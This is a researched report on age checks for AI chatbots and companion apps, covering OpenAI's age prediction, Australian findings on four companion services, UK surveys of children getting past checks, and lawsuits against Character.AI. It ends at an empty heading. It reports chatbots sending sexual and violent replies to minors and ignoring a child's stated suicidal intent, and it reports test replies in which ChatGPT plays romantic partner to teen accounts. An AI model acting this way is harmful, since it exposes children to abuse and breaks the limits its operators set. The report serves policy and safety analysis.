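Many children might meet an age check on a chatbot. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. The pornography figures suggest that if regulators press only the best-known companion services to add checks, some users will move to small services without them. A small operator will probably worry less about the 6p cost of each check than about losing adults who refuse it. Subscription services are in a better position because a paying user may already have given a credit card number.

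Switching services to avoid an age check may appeal less to a teenager who has used a companion for months than to one visiting a pornography site, who can find much the same material elsewhere within seconds. The companion user would lose a character that remembers earlier conversations, and may prefer to stay and use a parent's face or licence to pass the check. New users have no such attachment, so a check at sign-up could send them to other services as easily as it does visitors to pornography sites.

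Exposure to sexual content would also be harder to measure on companion apps than on pornography sites. Anyone can open a pornography site and see whether it checks ages and what it shows before the check. On a companion app, sexual content may appear only after a long private conversation. Tracking software would record that a 14-year-old had spent an hour in the app, but not whether they spent it on homework or sexual role play. That record would show that the age check had failed if the app was for adults only, but it couldn't be used to judge the filters on a service that admits teenagers.

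Most services in the July review checked a user's age only once. This matters more when an account lasts for months and other people in the household can use the phone. Age inference could detect a change of user, but its delay is a more serious problem for a companion, because the conversations it must analyse first may already be sexual.

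## Age checks on ChatGPT and companion apps in use

OpenAI has used age inference on ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, since January 2026. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many teenagers use it like a companion app, and OpenAI planned to use the same age checks to keep them out of an erotic mode. Dedicated companion services have disclosed less about their checks, and most of the public information comes from answers that Australia's regulator forced four operators to give.

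### How OpenAI sorts accounts

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system as it was at launch. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, covers the current version. Together they describe these steps:

1. A new user states an age. If it is between 13 and 17, the account goes straight into the teen experience, which limits sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things.
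2. For an account registered to an adult, software estimates whether the user is really under 18. It uses the topics of conversation, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, the age of the account and the stated age.
3. If the software estimates that the user may be under 18, it moves the account into the teen experience. The account stays open, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
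4. An adult who wants to leave the teen experience can go to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If the user provides a document, Persona reads the birth date and compares the portrait with the selfie.
5. Persona sends OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age, and deletes the selfie or document within seven days. If the result is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections.
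6. The software keeps making new estimates for unverified accounts, so an account can move into the teen experience long after sign-up.

Repeating the age estimate gives the software more chances to detect a teenager who registered with a false birth date. Ofcom's objection to age inference still applies, because the teenager can use the adult version until the software has enough data to estimate their age.

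OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once Persona has confirmed that the user is an adult. If a 14-year-old then starts using a parent's verified account, even months of homework questions will not trigger a new estimate. Unverified accounts can have a similar problem. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a minor on a family computer may get an adult profile based on someone else's use.

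The selfie route also has the weaknesses of facial age estimation, and OpenAI's descriptions don't give the pass mark.

### Adults in the teen experience

Soon after the rollout began, adults complained that ChatGPT had classed them as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some also objected to proving their age, which they considered an invasion of privacy. Such complaints show that false rejections happen but don't measure how often.

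In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But its help page now says that adults whose accounts moved into the teen experience after a new age estimate can verify at any time, and that the option may not be available in other situations. For a while, a fault in the mobile apps also showed the "Verify age" button to people who couldn't use it.

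Most adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors lose fairly little, since they keep their accounts and can still ask questions, write and study. An adult who uses ChatGPT as a romantic partner loses more, because the teen experience restricts that use. An adult wrongly rejected by an adults-only companion app would lose the whole service.

### How often the software took minors for adults

The only public figure for how often OpenAI's age-checking software mistakes minors for adults comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. The software had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The Journal put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* also gives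 the 12% figure but takes it from the Journal's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The two numbers would mean that about 12 million minors a week get the adult version of ChatGPT, but this figure is probably rough. OpenAI puts a teenager who truthfully gives an age of 15 into the teen experience without estimating their age, so the error rate may apply only to minors who registered as adults, which would make the total smaller. But the error rate for those minors could be higher than 12%. OpenAI could measure its errors only on people whose real ages it knew, and if it used teenagers who had been honest about their age, they may have been less able to seem older than teenagers who give a false birth date.

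The 12% figure for age inference is close to that of the Chinese laboratory system, which missed about 10% of minors in artificial dialogues. OpenAI's software has account data as well as text, but it has to classify real users, some of whom want to pass as adults.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different error rate, about 10% across users. That could be a less precise version of the 12%, or it could include adults classed as minors. To illustrate the second reading, suppose ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and the software misjudged 10% of all users and 12% of the minors. It would treat 12 million minors as adults and put 88 million adults in the teen experience. The other 88 million minors would also be there, so half of the people in the teen experience would be adults.

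Neither figure is recent. When OpenAI launched its teen product in August 2026, it began publishing results of tests on how its models answer teenagers, including on sexual content. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives no error rate for the software that classifies users as teenagers. OpenAI may have improved that software since March, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### The adult mode that did not launch

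Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The company scheduled this "adult mode" for December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. At launch it would have covered text only.

In January, OpenAI briefed its wellbeing and AI advisory council on the plan, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the protections. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead. In early March it postponed the launch, saying it wanted to work on other products first but still planned to release the mode.

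Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. According to The Next Web, which drew on that report, advisers worried about emotional attachment, some staff questioned whether the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw little profit in return for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. It also reports that engineers had trouble making the models produce lawful erotica without unlawful scenarios. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when the engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

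Even a perfect age check would therefore have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI said it would carry out long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch the adult mode. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions applied to requests for erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

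The decision made OpenAI's age errors much less dangerous. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult still gets weaker filters and no teen protections, but ChatGPT is supposed to refuse erotica. With an adult mode, the same error could have given the child access to erotic conversations that the product was designed to provide.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide on 18 August 2026. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia. The age prediction system from January assigns accounts to it, so the launch mainly changed the experience users get after the age check.

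OpenAI tightened its rules on relationships as well as sex. With users under 18, ChatGPT is meant to avoid using romantic language, claiming to have feelings, or doing anything that could make them emotionally dependent on it.

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT followed the rule when a message was openly romantic, such as one about wanting to kiss it. But when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them, or whether it had seen any attractive men at the gym, ChatGPT answered as if it were their partner. Although none of these replies was sexual, they show that a user can set up a romance by treating it as already under way, which is how many companion role plays start.

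The testers also compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in the replies. ChatGPT for Teens therefore requires only a check of whether the user is under 18. This simplifies classification, but a limit suited to a 13-year-old may push a 17-year-old towards a service with fewer limits.

In the same group's test of age prediction, accounts registered to adults stayed in adult mode after testers wrote that they were 13. The testers used several accounts with a stated age of 19 and started more than 160 new chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They also talked about summer camps, wanting a driving licence and needing their parents' permission.

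This result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate for accounts of that kind. If each account independently had a 12% chance of being missed, the software would miss three in a row only about once in 580 attempts. But the accounts weren't independent, since they were all new and followed similar scripts. The most likely explanation is that the software needs more than a week of history before it overrides a stated adult age, and that the 12% rate applies to older accounts.

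If so, protection is weakest in the first weeks of a new account, when a teenager who has just lied about their age is trying out the service. In January, OpenAI said it would "default to a safer experience" when it had incomplete information about someone's age. A week-old account with a stated age of 19 whose user talks about middle school seems to fit that description, yet the testers' accounts stayed in adult mode. Fowler, who works with the institute, argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require a stronger age check before giving them access.

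A simple fix would be for OpenAI to temporarily restrict an account and ask for age verification when the user says they are a minor. The reply in which ChatGPT referred to the user as 13 shows that the language model had this information, but nothing passed it to the software that sets the account's age category. Some adults would be restricted by mistake after quoting a child or playing one in a story, but they could verify their age with Persona to lift the restriction.

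### Four companion apps in Australia

In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking what they had done to protect children from July to September that year. None of the four had robust age checks, and they differed widely in how well their filters and staff could compensate. The table combines their answers with eSafety's survey of Australian children. The percentages for checks are shares of each company's models.

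| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 17 who had used it | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Staff working on safety and moderation | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models with no check of users' messages for pornography | None | 22% | 50% | All |
| Models with no check of users' messages for new child abuse material | None | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Action against users below the minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |

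The percentages count models, not conversations. Nomi's are consistent with a total of only six models, so half would be three, including Nomi's own model, which had no check for pornography. If most users talked to that model, most messages went to a model without the check. Chai's percentages leave out a model hosted by an outside partner and several that don't generate text or pictures.

Checks on replies had more gaps. Character.AI said it used classifiers on the output of every relevant model. Chub AI used none and instead chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. eSafety's findings give two conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no check on replies for pornography, a third and two thirds. Nomi's main model had no such check.

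Nomi had seven staff and said they spent some of their time on safety, although nobody was assigned to it. A company that size can still buy an age check, but moderation is harder to staff because someone has to read complaints, test new models and deal with serious cases as they arrive.

eSafety also asked how accurate the companies' safety tools were, and the answers are revealing for a question about reliability. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had known some of them more than a year earlier but no longer kept a record. Chai graded its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall and estimated how common harmful material was, but that its methods did not translate into an error rate. A regulator could ask for those measurements directly, since recall would show what share of the sexual replies a filter catches.

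In those three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography from users around the world as breaches of its rules. Chai confirmed 504 and Nomi none. Nomi's zero is weak evidence about its content, because its users could not share their characters and so saw only their own. Adults who wanted sexual role play had little reason to report it, and teenagers who wanted it had even less.

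### What the four companies did next

From July 2025, Chub AI blocked explicit characters for Australian users, but for some searches it showed a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN". An operator that tells users how to get around its own block is not seriously trying to enforce it. According to eSafety, Chub AI left Australia on 1 October 2025 by blocking the whole country. That was two weeks before the formal notices went out, so earlier contact with the regulator or the approaching rules may have prompted it.

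An operator that blocks a country checks users' location instead of their age, using their internet address. The block affects adults and children equally. Teenagers who use a VPN can still reach the service, which by the operator's own account had no filter for pornography.

Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia on 8 March 2026, the day before new rules on material unsuitable for children took effect. Anyone can still download the app, but chatting requires a paid subscription. Having to pay will put off some teenagers, particularly those who only want to try the app, but it isn't an age check. A teenager can pay through a family's app-store account, and Chai can't tell from the payment who is typing.

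Nomi promised to implement "further age assurance functionality", but that promise does not itself restrict minors' access. It also added a hidden instruction for every character to refuse child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. The instruction covers unlawful content but not ordinary sexual role play with a 15-year-old user.

Character.AI made the largest change, introducing age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removing the chat function from its under-18 version. eSafety called the companies' changes positive developments, given the gaps it had found, but it has not reported testing any of these changes.

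### Character.AI without teenage chat

Before the change, Character.AI ran a restricted version for minors. It had a narrower choice of characters, a separate model with extra safeguards, stricter classifiers, information for parents and a notice after an hour of use. In the tests, adults posing as minors had received many sexual replies from this version, even though their accounts listed minors' ages.

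In October 2025 Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. They could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-inference software and outside tools, including Persona.

After this change, the operator's main problem is knowing users' ages rather than controlling content. Teenagers who gave their true age could previously still use a limited companion, so they had less reason to lie than they do now that they lose the character altogether. More of them will therefore try to pass as adults just as the age check becomes the main protection.

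If a Character.AI account has listed an age of 14 for a year, the company can require proof before changing it to 19. That record doesn't help if the teenager opens a new account with a new email address. They would lose their old conversations but could find the same public character again within minutes.

Character.AI told eSafety that it had filters against explicit material for all users, with stricter ones for minors. Mistaking a minor for an adult should therefore matter less there than on services such as Chai and Chub AI, where adults could turn sexual content on.

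How well the new checks work is unknown. Useful evidence would include the share of known minors the software classified as adults, the number of teenagers who opened a second account, and the share of adults sent to Persona by mistake. eSafety found that the checks exist, but its findings include none of these figures, and it is uncertain who would publish them now that Character.AI is bankrupt.

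### Meta and xAI

In January 2026, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers from using AI characters on all its apps until it had a new version with parental controls, but they could keep using its general assistant, Meta AI, with age-appropriate protections. The block applied to anyone who had given a teenage birth date and to self-declared adults whom Meta's age-inference software flagged as suspected teenagers.

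In 2025, The Wall Street Journal found a gap in Meta's fix, which relied on the age listed in the account. Extending the block to suspected teenagers addresses this gap only to the extent that the software identifies them. On Instagram, a teenager who tries to change a listed age to 18 or over has to provide a document or a video selfie, but someone who registers as an adult from the start avoids that check.

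Meta described the pause as temporary, so its controls on characters may change again. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, TechRepublic reported.

xAI's checks were much weaker when Common Sense Media finished testing Grok in January 2026. They relied at most on self-declaration, so a false birth date was enough to reach companions designed for erotic role play. Common Sense Media called Grok "Not Safe for Teens".

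### What each strategy requires the operator to know

Operators have three broad ways of keeping sexual interactions away from minors. They can exclude minors, give them a restricted version, or remove sexual content for everyone. These approaches differ in what the operator has to know about its users and its chatbot's replies.

| Strategy | What the operator must know about users | What it must know about replies | What a minor gets after passing as an adult |
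|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude minors | Whether each person is 18 or over | Nothing extra, if no minors get in | The full adult service |
| Restricted version for minors | Whether each person is 18 or over | Which replies to minors are sexual | The full adult service |
| No sexual content for anyone | Nothing | Which replies to anyone are sexual | The same service as everyone else |

Excluding minors entirely relies least on the filters and most on the age check. The operator has to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, where faces and writing are least informative. Mistakes are serious because they either give a minor full access or shut an adult out completely. An operator that depends on subscriptions will be tempted to make the check easy to pass.

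A restricted version needs the same information about age, but the operator can be stricter. Putting a 20-year-old in a teen mode annoys them less than closing their account, so the operator can place everyone there until it has good evidence that they are adults. OpenAI stated a version of this principle, though the test accounts suggest that it doesn't apply the principle to everyone who claims to be an adult. This strategy can fail at either the age check or the filters. On Character.AI, the filters failed on accounts that listed a teenager's age. On ChatGPT, the age check failed, so the teen filters never turned on.

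If an operator removes sexual content for everyone, minors can't unlock it with a false birth date. The operator still has to recognise a sexual reply in a long story, and to do so on every model it runs, which Nomi and Chub AI were not doing. OpenAI's experience suggests that applying one rule to all users is easier than allowing adults lawful erotica while blocking unlawful scenes, which requires software to tell one kind of sexual content from another. However, adults would lose something many of them want, and some companion services would lose much of their business.

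eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says operators of companion chatbots must either prevent them from generating sexually explicit material or use appropriate age assurance. The first option requires no personal data about age, which is an advantage for adults who don't want to show identification to use a chatbot. The second keeps sexual content available to adults, but an error in the age check can expose a minor to it.

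Companies can also combine the strategies, which makes a mistake about a user's age less serious. ChatGPT has a teen mode and also refuses to write erotica for adults. Character.AI bars minors from chat and filters explicit material for adults. If 12% of minors passed as adults on either service, they would still face content filters, though imperfect ones. On a companion app that offers explicit role play to adults, the same 12% would have access to it unless the operator also looked for signs of age in their conversations.

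A small operator's choice between age checks and content filters may depend on what it can buy. An outside supplier can provide an age check for pennies per user and connect it only at the sign-up page. The operator can also buy content filters, but it has to connect them to every model, keep them working when it changes models, and test them on role plays that last for weeks.

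## What children report about getting past age checks

Two official British publications in July 2026 gave very different impressions of how often children get past age checks. In a government survey released on 14 July, 39% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had done so at least once. Two days later, Ofcom reported that circumvention appeared low, citing a survey in which 5% said they had done it. The figures differ mainly because the first survey counted giving a false birth date as getting past a check, while the second covered only stronger checks.

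### How the government survey worked

The 39% comes from BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned. BMG surveyed 2,299 children through online panels between 18 and 29 May 2026. Of these, 2,029 formed a sample representative of the UK by age, gender, country and social class. BMG added another 270 who had used a VPN in the previous three months, to have enough VPN users to analyse. It then weighted the results so that these extra children did not inflate the overall figures.

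In most cases, a parent answered some questions first and then handed the device to the child. Only 217 of the 785 respondents aged 16 or 17 took the survey without going through a parent. Children who think a parent may see their answers have a reason to deny getting past an age check, although some teenagers may exaggerate.

One result suggests that some children underreported VPN use. Of the children surveyed, 4% said early on that they had never used a VPN and later that they had changed their apparent location to get past an age check. BMG Research suggests they may have been more open because the later question stressed that nobody else would see their individual answers. Some may instead have changed their location without a VPN.

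### Weak checks and strong checks

Most age checks that children encounter rely on self-declaration. In the survey, 57% of children had ticked a box to confirm their age and 56% had entered a birth date, while 45% had ever encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan, identity document, payment card or outside identity app.

The table shows how children said they got past age checks. The third column converts each result to a share of all children aged 11 to 17.

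| Method | Share of the group asked | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| **Children who had got past a check** | | |
| Posed as someone older | 63% | 24% |
| Changed their apparent location | 27% | 10% |
| Used some other method | 22% | 8% |
| **Children who had posed as someone older** | | |
| Gave a false birth date | 45% | About 11% |
| Used a parent's or relative's identification | 11% | About 3% |
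| Used someone else's identification | 5% | About 1% |
| Used altered images or a disguise | 6% | About 1% |

The figures in the last four rows are rough because they come from an optional question that many children skipped. Children who had used a parent's passport may have been less willing to answer than those who had typed a false birth date.

BMG Research concludes that most reported circumvention involved self-declaration. This is probably right, since giving a false birth date was by far the most common way of posing as someone older. But the conclusion also rests partly on which checks children had encountered. Of those who had got past a check, 73% had encountered a tick box and 71% a request for a birth date. They did not necessarily get past every check they encountered, and 60% had also encountered a strong one.

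Borrowed identification, altered images and disguises are useful mainly against strong checks. If no child named more than one of these methods, the three rows add up to about 5% of all children. Changing location avoids the check, so even a very accurate face scan makes no difference.

Of the children who had posed as someone older, 71% said it was easy, as did 64% of those who had changed their location. The 71% figure is weak evidence about how easy it is to get past face scans or document checks, because many of these children had only typed a false birth date. Among children who had encountered the different checks, 86% called uploading a government document effective at keeping out people their age, compared with 73% for face scans and 50% for entering a birth date.

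### What children were trying to reach

Many of the children who got past a check wanted a game or a social media account. Of those who had posed as someone older, 41% had most recently done so to use social media they were too young for, and 20% to reach adult content, which in this survey included violent material and anything rated 18. Of those who had changed their location, 35% had most recently done so to reach adult content. These figures imply that between 5% and 8% of all children had most recently used one of the two methods to reach adult content, depending on how many had used both. That range is a better guide than the 39% to children's demand for an adults-only companion.

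More children avoid checks by choosing a different service. In all, 53% said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game to avoid a check or get around it easily, including 37% who chose one because it had no check and 34% who chose one because its check was easy to pass. Of the children who chose a service with no check, 21% wanted adult content (about 8% of all children), as did 30% of those who chose one with an easy check (about 10% of all children).

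These answers support the evidence from web traffic that some users move to sites without checks. However, 32% of the children who had picked a service without a check did so for online shopping, and BMG Research warns that some may have been thinking of sites that don't need age checks. The 53% is therefore too high as an estimate of displacement from age-restricted services.

The survey also included 191 children who had got past an age check and had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months. Of these, 35% had seen it only after getting past a check, 45% had seen it both that way and without getting past one, and 20% had seen it only without getting past one. A stronger check would not have helped this last group unless it covered more services.

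### Why Ofcom's figure is so much lower

*Children's Online Experiences* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around age checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past 12 months. The question described checks that involve credit card details, a photo of an identity document or a face scan. The figures come from Ofcom's yearly survey of children's media use, carried out online and face to face between November 2025 and February 2026.

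In a separate Ofcom survey of 2,167 children in March 2026, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach age-restricted content or features. Another 11% had used a VPN but didn't say why. If all of them had used it for that purpose, the figure would be 16%.

Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, reported a result much closer to the government's. It surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and about a third of the children said they had got past a check in the previous two months (Farrant, 2026, *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*). Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* gives figures of 13% for entering a false birth date and 9% for using someone else's login. The total evidently includes checks that only ask users to state their age, as Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize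 importance of enforcement* points out.

| Survey | Ages | Period | What counted | Share who had done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever | Getting past any check, weak or strong | 39% |
| Internet Matters | 9–16 | Two months | Getting past any check, weak or strong | 32% |
| Ofcom, media use | 13–17 | 12 months | Getting past a strong check | 5% |
| Ofcom, VPN use | 11–17 | Six months | Using a VPN to reach age-restricted content or features | 5% |

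Most of the gap between the surveys comes from the type of check. In both surveys that counted false birth dates, about a third of children or more had got past a check. In the government survey, roughly 5% of children used methods aimed at strong checks, the same share as in Ofcom's media survey. The match is partly luck, because the surveys covered different ages and periods and many children skipped the question about methods.

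The age range doesn't explain the gap. Older teenagers get past checks more often, so limiting the government survey to 13- to 17-year-olds would raise its figure from 39% to 43%. The length of the period a survey asks about probably matters little for weak checks, since Internet Matters found a rate of 32% over only two months. It may matter more for strong checks. Most British services introduced these around July 2025, so Ofcom's 12-month question covered at least five months when they were still uncommon. Teenagers asked the same question today would have met more strong checks and had more chances to get past one.

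Ofcom acknowledges that both of its figures may also be too low because children don't like to admit this behaviour to a researcher. The same applies to the government survey, but children probably find it easier to admit giving a false birth date than using a parent's passport.

The 5% in Ofcom's survey can also make strong checks look harder to get past than they are, because it is a share of all teenagers, including those who have never encountered one. In the government survey, about half of 16- and 17-year-olds had encountered a strong check. If the same was true in Ofcom's survey, about one in ten of the teenagers who had encountered a strong check had got past one in the past year.

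### Why surveys can't give a success rate

In the government survey, 39% of children had got past an age check and another 14% had tried and failed, so about three quarters of those who had tried had succeeded at least once. The survey counted children rather than attempts, so this figure is not the success rate per attempt.

Suppose a face scan stops nine out of ten attempts by minors, and each attempt is independent. A child who tries ten times still has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The survey would record that child the same way as one who typed a false birth date and passed the first time. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to watch teenagers attempt a particular check, with parental consent, and record every failure.

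Children also can't report on checks they don't notice. Age inference runs in the background, so a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT's software misclassifies as an adult may not know there was a check. A child whose father completes a face scan for them may not think of this as getting around one.

An official survey that estimated how many children had a false age on their online profiles has ended. According to the notice for Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, the release was cancelled because the method is no longer feasible.

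None of these figures is specific to companion AI, and general surveys include too few companion users to provide a reliable one. Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, and that 11% of those users had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That is about 6% of all children that age, or around 140 children in a sample the size of the government's. If 5% of them had got past a strong check, the result would be based on seven children. A survey would need to recruit extra companion users, as BMG Research did with VPN users.

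### How parents help, and what they don't know

About one in six parents in the Internet Matters survey said they had helped their children get past age checks, according to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*. The figure was much lower in the government survey, where 10% of the children who had got past a check, or 4% of all children, said they had learned how from a parent. The surveys asked different questions, and a parent can complete a check for a child without teaching the child how. The children in the Internet Matters survey were also younger, and younger children may need more help.

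Parents play a larger part in VPN use. Among children who had used a VPN, 22% had a parent's help setting it up, and 43% of current users said a parent paid for it. Most of these parents probably wanted privacy or foreign television. But a VPN that a parent installs for the whole household can make a child appear to be abroad, and the child may then bypass British age checks without trying to.

A parent's approval also depends on the service. Ofcom found that 25% of parents would let their child use social media before the minimum age. Presumably far fewer would help a 14-year-old use an AI companion that offers sexual role play, so the figures for parental help may be too high for these companions.

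A child can also use a parent's identity without permission. One mother told Ofcom that her 11-year-old had been using TikTok's live-streaming feature through an account in her name. When TikTok asked for proof of age, he sent photographs of her driving licence. TikTok then asked for pictures of her to compare with the licence, and he kept failing the check. She didn't know how he had originally got access to the feature.

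Many parents don't know that their children have got past a check. In the government survey, 14% of all parents didn't know their child had done so, which is more than a third of the parents whose children had. The share was highest among parents of 16- and 17-year-olds, at 18%. These parents were also the least likely to restrict what their child did online, with 22% saying they didn't try to, compared with 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds.

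Friends were the most common source of advice on getting past checks. BMG Research gives two figures, 50% and 59%, for the share of children who had learned how from others their own age. Among children in households with four or more children, 54% had got past a check, compared with 35% of only children. An older sibling can provide a face or a licence for the check as well as advice, though the survey doesn't show how often that happened.

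### What children say would deter them

BMG Research asked the children who had got past an age check what might make them less likely to do it again. They could choose several answers, and none got a majority.

| Possible deterrent | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get around or seem more accurate | 44% |
| A permanent ban on the account | 40% |
| A message to their parents if they try | 39% |
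| A better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Getting into trouble with their parents | 36% |
| Nothing | 12% |

These are predictions, and a teenager may act differently when they have to pass the check to reach a favourite character. A ban would probably deter established companion users more than new ones, who could open another account and lose almost nothing.

Notifying parents could also help, since fewer than half of the Australian parents whose children used AI companions knew they did. But the teenagers an operator most needs to reach are those who registered as adults, and it has no parent to contact for them.

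Warnings about risk look less promising than the 36% suggests, because most children who had got past a check did so despite already knowing of some danger. Only 6% of them said that none of the listed risks would apply to them, and about half recognised that they might see something upsetting.

Among children who had used a VPN, 34% said that having to prove their age regularly would put them off, compared with 25% of other children.

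## Lawsuits, fines and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Lawsuits have made public some of the messages that real children exchanged with AI companions, which surveys and tests can't do. The cases can show how controls may have failed a particular child, but not how many other children received sexual replies. Families usually sue after the most serious harm, and their lawyers choose the excerpts. Most of the allegations also remain unproven because the cases settled.

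### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

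The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a separate case, describes her allegations in more detail. Sewell had highly sexual conversations with characters based on a television series and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents had limited his internet use and warned him about predatory strangers and bullying, but had never heard of this kind of AI.

A stricter age check might not have protected him, because Character.AI's minimum age was 13 and a 14-year-old could use the service without lying. The company lacked an effective limit on sexual replies to teenagers, and it announced special protections for them only in December 2024, after his death and the lawsuit. Its own software generated these replies and could have checked them, so the company didn't need a parent's complaint to learn about them.

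### The 2025 ruling on speech and products

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss Garcia's case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim, so Conway made no finding about what happened to Sewell.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to treat the replies as speech, because the defendants had not explained why words put together by a language model should count.

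The other dispute was whether the app was a product. If it was, Garcia could argue that its design was defective, as she might with an unsafe car seat. Conway allowed these claims where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas expressed in the chats. Under this distinction, a parent could bring a claim over the app's failure to check a child's age, but not over a character's views on love.

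The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. The ruling therefore let Garcia pursue claims about both tasks an operator has to get right, identifying minors and controlling what the chatbot sends them. It did not decide how accurate either control had to be, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### Five family suits and their settlement

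Four more family suits followed. The Kentucky complaint lists them and describes the Peralta case at length.

| Case | Filed | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Florida | October 2024 | Sexual relationship with a chatbot; the boy, 14, died by suicide |
| Two families, Texas | December 2024 | Self-harm after using the app; sexual replies to a young girl |
| Peralta, Colorado | September 2025 | Sexual and violent replies from several characters; the girl, 13, died by suicide |
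| T.S., Colorado | September 2025 | Highly sexual interactions with a minor |
| "Nina J.", New York | September 2025 | Highly sexual interactions with a minor |

Juliana Peralta died in November 2023. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a *60 Minutes* investigation that reported that between 10 and 20 chatbots had started chats with her, often sexually explicit ones. She said 55 times that she intended to kill herself, but the app never alerted her parents or sought other help. If the report is right, removing one character would not have solved the problem. Juliana was also old enough to use the service under its own rules.

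The Texas case included a girl who, according to her family, started using Character.AI at nine and repeatedly received sexual replies. An effective age check at sign-up would have blocked her, because she was four years below the minimum age.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle the family suits. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five settled wrongful-death cases. The Kentucky complaint also includes five family suits, but only two of them concerned a death. The court formally dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, according to Jones.

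Because the cases settled, no jury heard the evidence. If authentic, the chat excerpts are fairly strong evidence that a child received sexual replies. They are much weaker evidence that the replies caused a death, since a jury would also have had to consider the child's mental health, family and school life.

### Claims against Google, the founders and investors

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the app, its underlying language-model technology, and had played a substantial part in integrating it into the app. She also argued that Google knew of the dangers and helped Character.AI by providing computing services. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

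Conway let both claims against Google proceed. The ruling is a warning to model providers, but Garcia alleged that Google did much more than rent out a standard model. A company that sells the same API to thousands of customers could argue that it took no part in designing any one companion app. Because the case settled, that argument also remains untested.

The venture capital firms that financed Character.AI were not defendants, so Garcia's case didn't test whether investing in a companion company is enough to create liability. Google's position differed because it allegedly had a technical role.

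Kentucky also sued the founders personally. The state alleges that they knew the risks because Google had refused, on safety grounds, to release two earlier chatbots they had worked on. It quotes Shazeer as saying in 2023 that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". The quotation suggests that the founders put speed first, but it doesn't show that they knew the chatbots were having sexual conversations with children. Internal reports or complaints would be better evidence of that.

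### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

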